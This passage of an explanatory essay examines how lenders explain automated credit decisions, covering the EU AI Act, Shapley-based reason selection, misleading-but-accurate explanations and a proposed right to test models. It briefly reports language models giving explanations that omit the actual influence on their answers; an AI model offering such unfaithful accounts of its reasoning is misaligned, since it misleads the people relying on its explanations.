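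Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers significant decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess creditworthiness, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Under the original Act, the right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

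The "procedure" in Article 86 is the organization's, not the model's internal computation. A lender would have to say truthfully whether the model made the decision alone or informed an employee's decision, but wouldn't have to describe the model's layers. The letter in the earlier example would not meet this requirement, because it credited the decision to a loan officer who didn't exist.

### How a bank's researchers chose the reasons

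None of these laws settles how to pick the principal reasons when a model combines many factors. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for this purpose, and for which the bank later sought a patent. It works in four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognize, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile, which is a set of values that the model would approve.
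3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in score between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The result depends on the reference profile. Suppose the lender's model scores each applicant as their margin minus their zone's threshold, and approves anyone who scores at least 0. The applicant in zone Z scores 25 − 30 = −5. The table shows how their shortfall divides under three reference profiles, all of which the lender would approve.

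| Reference profile | Score | Due to income | Due to debt | Due to postcode | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 55, debt 30, outside zone Z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Postcode |
| Income 55, debt 25, in zone Z | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Debt |
| Income 80, debt 20, outside zone Z | 40 | 25 | 10 | 10 | Income |

Every row is arithmetically correct, so a lender that wanted to avoid mentioning postcodes could do so without a false calculation.

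Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile close to the line between approval and refusal, because a notice should show where the applicant fell short of qualifying. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration used a much stronger profile, with a favourable value on every feature. The advice from Shanklin and colleagues would exclude the third row, but it gives no basis for choosing between the first two, which are both near the line. Those two rows are the ones that matter to someone who suspects unfair treatment.

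One method the official commentary accepts compares the applicant on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. Nine in ten of the lender's applicants live outside zone Z. If the same is true of those who only just qualified, their average margin is about 21, lower than this applicant's 25. The applicant's income and debt, taken together, then count in their favour, and the postcode accounts for the whole shortfall. In the United States, a letter that named only debt would therefore be hard to defend.

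A second difficulty arises when factors add risk only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the model's measure of risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

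Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone wouldn't always work either. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice, just as removing word *a* or word *b* alone changed nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that splitting joint effects needs a justification that the bank's researchers haven't given, but they don't propose a replacement. In their example, a lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, which the commentary allows, but with a larger model someone would have to choose which factors to name.

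### Are these the actual reasons?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch*, make a more basic objection. They argue that explanations of opaque models can't supply what lawmakers want from them:

1. Laws that require explanations seek the reasons that produced the decision. A Canadian bill, which has since lapsed, would have required "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction".
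2. The leading explanation methods construct their accounts after the model has produced its output.
3. Several different accounts can fit the same output, so a person can't safely plan around any one of them.
4. The account that reaches the person may not contain the actual reasons, so it can't support a judgement that someone deserves blame.

They call such explanations "insincere-by-design". Like Rudin, they recommend readable models instead, and they accept that these will sometimes be less accurate.

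The charge is strongest against surrogates such as LIME's, which may omit a factor that decided the case. Explanations that come from rerunning the lender's own model are less open to it, because a statement such as "With a debt of 25 you would have got the loan" is true whether someone finds it out before or after the decision.

Having several explanations doesn't show that any of them is false, either. Freiesleben and König, who weren't replying to Babic and Cohen, argue that simple explanations can't be faithful to every aspect of a complicated model, and that each method describes some aspects and neglects others. In their view, someone can manipulate SHAP or LIME, but not every method at once. That reassures an auditor with access to several methods, but does little for an applicant who gets one letter from the company that chose the method. The problem in the table of reference profiles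 was also who chose which truth to report. A regulator could limit that choice by specifying the comparison.

A readable model wouldn't have solved the problem in zone Z. The lender's rule has only two thresholds, and anyone could follow it, but the lender left one of them out of the letter. An investigator assigning blame should judge the people who put the rule into the model or decided to keep it. Even a perfect account of the model wouldn't reveal their motives, so the investigator would need the lender's records and testimony from its staff.

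### Understandable, accurate and trusted

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) separate two requirements that are easy to confuse when writing a letter to explain a decision. An explanation is *meaningful* if its intended readers understand it. It meets the requirement of *explanation accuracy* if it correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process, or both. The "or" leaves open whether an accurate explanation has to describe the mechanism. Phillips and colleagues allow simple explanations to omit detail that only experts need and accept that a fuller account may be harder to use.

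An explanation that is meaningful but inaccurate can do more harm than no explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani demonstrated this in 2020 with a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They produced rules that closely matched the model's decisions but mentioned only factors that people find acceptable, such as a history of missed court dates. The rules could match the decisions because these factors were correlated with race and gender. Participants with legal training were almost ten times as likely to trust the model after reading these rules as after reading rules that mentioned race and gender, so the rules misled them despite closely matching the model's decisions. Participants could have exposed the omission by changing only the race or gender in a defendant's record, but they had only the rules.

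Later experiments support this. Danry and colleagues asked about 1,200 people to judge news headlines with an AI system's help. False explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, and they strengthened belief in false headlines more than a wrong label alone did. Those explanations were about the news, not about the model, so the result bears only indirectly on loan letters. Hong and Roth's study is more directly relevant. Its volunteers became much more confident after reading a language model's explanations, but they predicted its answers hardly any better.

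Freiesleben and König conclude that explanations should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, and that researchers should stop treating trust itself as the goal. If applicants said in a survey that their letters were clear and convincing, that would show only that the letters were plausible.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

Loan officers misreport their reasons too. In an experiment that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. The language models' explanations in Turpin's study also omitted the effect of an option's position.

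Phillips and colleagues review many findings showing that people do badly on the standard of explanation accuracy. In studies of "choice blindness", people give reasons for choices they never made. People are also wrong about which facial features they use to recognize someone.

One could infer from this that Zerilli is right to hold machines only to the standard of the officials they replace. A stricter rule could also backfire, because a lender might replace its model with employees, and regulators could then no longer check the reasons for its decisions.

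Freiesleben and König reject the inference. They agree that people often justify a decision with good reasons when they don't know or don't reveal the actual ones, but they see this as a human failing that nobody needs to copy. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, adds that an algorithm can apply the same rule to thousands of people, and that nobody can cross-examine it as they could a human official. Its exact scores also make precise tests possible. Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that people's judgements can become less accurate when they put them into words, whereas rerunning a fixed model with altered inputs doesn't change the original decision.

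American credit law already applies much the same standard to decisions made by people and by models. When a person decides, the commentary requires reasons that relate to the factors that person "actually reviewed". When a scoring system decides, the reasons must relate to the factors actually scored. If both take part, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed, so a lender can't cite an employee's reason when the model rejected the applicant. A model's reasons are easier to check, because a tester can rerun the model in seconds with a different postcode on the form, which nobody can do with a loan officer's decision.

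This justifies checking machines more strictly than people, at least on claims about behaviour, which are easy to check. The poor record of human explanations shows only that regulators have had to tolerate errors they couldn't detect, so it doesn't weaken the case for stricter checks. But a refused applicant doesn't necessarily need an account of the model's internal steps as well, and the parity argument still has some force against a rule that would require one for every applicant.

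### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes to let people do these checks themselves. An explanation says why a decision was made, but someone who wants to challenge the decision has to find out whether it was correct. Under Stewart's proposal, the person affected would choose which features to vary in a counterfactual, rather than the company that supplies it.

After an adverse decision, they would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the model version that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores, without seeing the model's weights or training data. Any of four results would give grounds for an appeal:

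- the decision changes from refusal to approval
- the person's ranking moves by more than 15 percentile points
- their ranking moves by more than 5 points when they are already close to the threshold
- at least three changes show a pattern typical of discrimination

In Stewart's example, a hiring system rejects Maria, aged 58, because her score of 0.42 is below the threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. A successful test like this wouldn't reverse the decision, but the company would have to justify the difference in scores.

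Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 where they had some evidence of how the system behaved, but only one of the 11 where they had none. Challengers with evidence won more than 90% of the time whether the company's explanation was detailed, partial or absent.

Stewart acknowledges that these figures don't show that access causes challengers to win. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. When it was unclear whether challengers had access, Stewart counted them as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which made well-prepared challengers more likely to be placed in the "access" group. The argument from fairness doesn't depend on these figures, because people shouldn't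 lose just because they couldn't get evidence.

Companies may worry that applicants would use the tests to work out how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a complex model, although they would be more than enough to find the lender's two thresholds. Cheating by companies could be harder to prevent. A lender could program its test site to ignore postcodes while the live model kept using them, as some carmakers programmed their engines to pass emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits, compulsory logs and penalties.

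The applicant in zone Z could learn with a single query that changing the postcode turns the refusal into an approval, which the letter about debt gave them no reason to expect. They would have to think of trying it, although Stewart wants standard sets of tests for people who don't know where to start. They would then need a law that treats what they found as a wrong. In six of Stewart's cases, people who sued online platforms had full evidence of how the algorithms worked and still lost, because American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, so the applicant could prove that their postcode caused the refusal and still have no claim under the regulation unless they could also prove intent.
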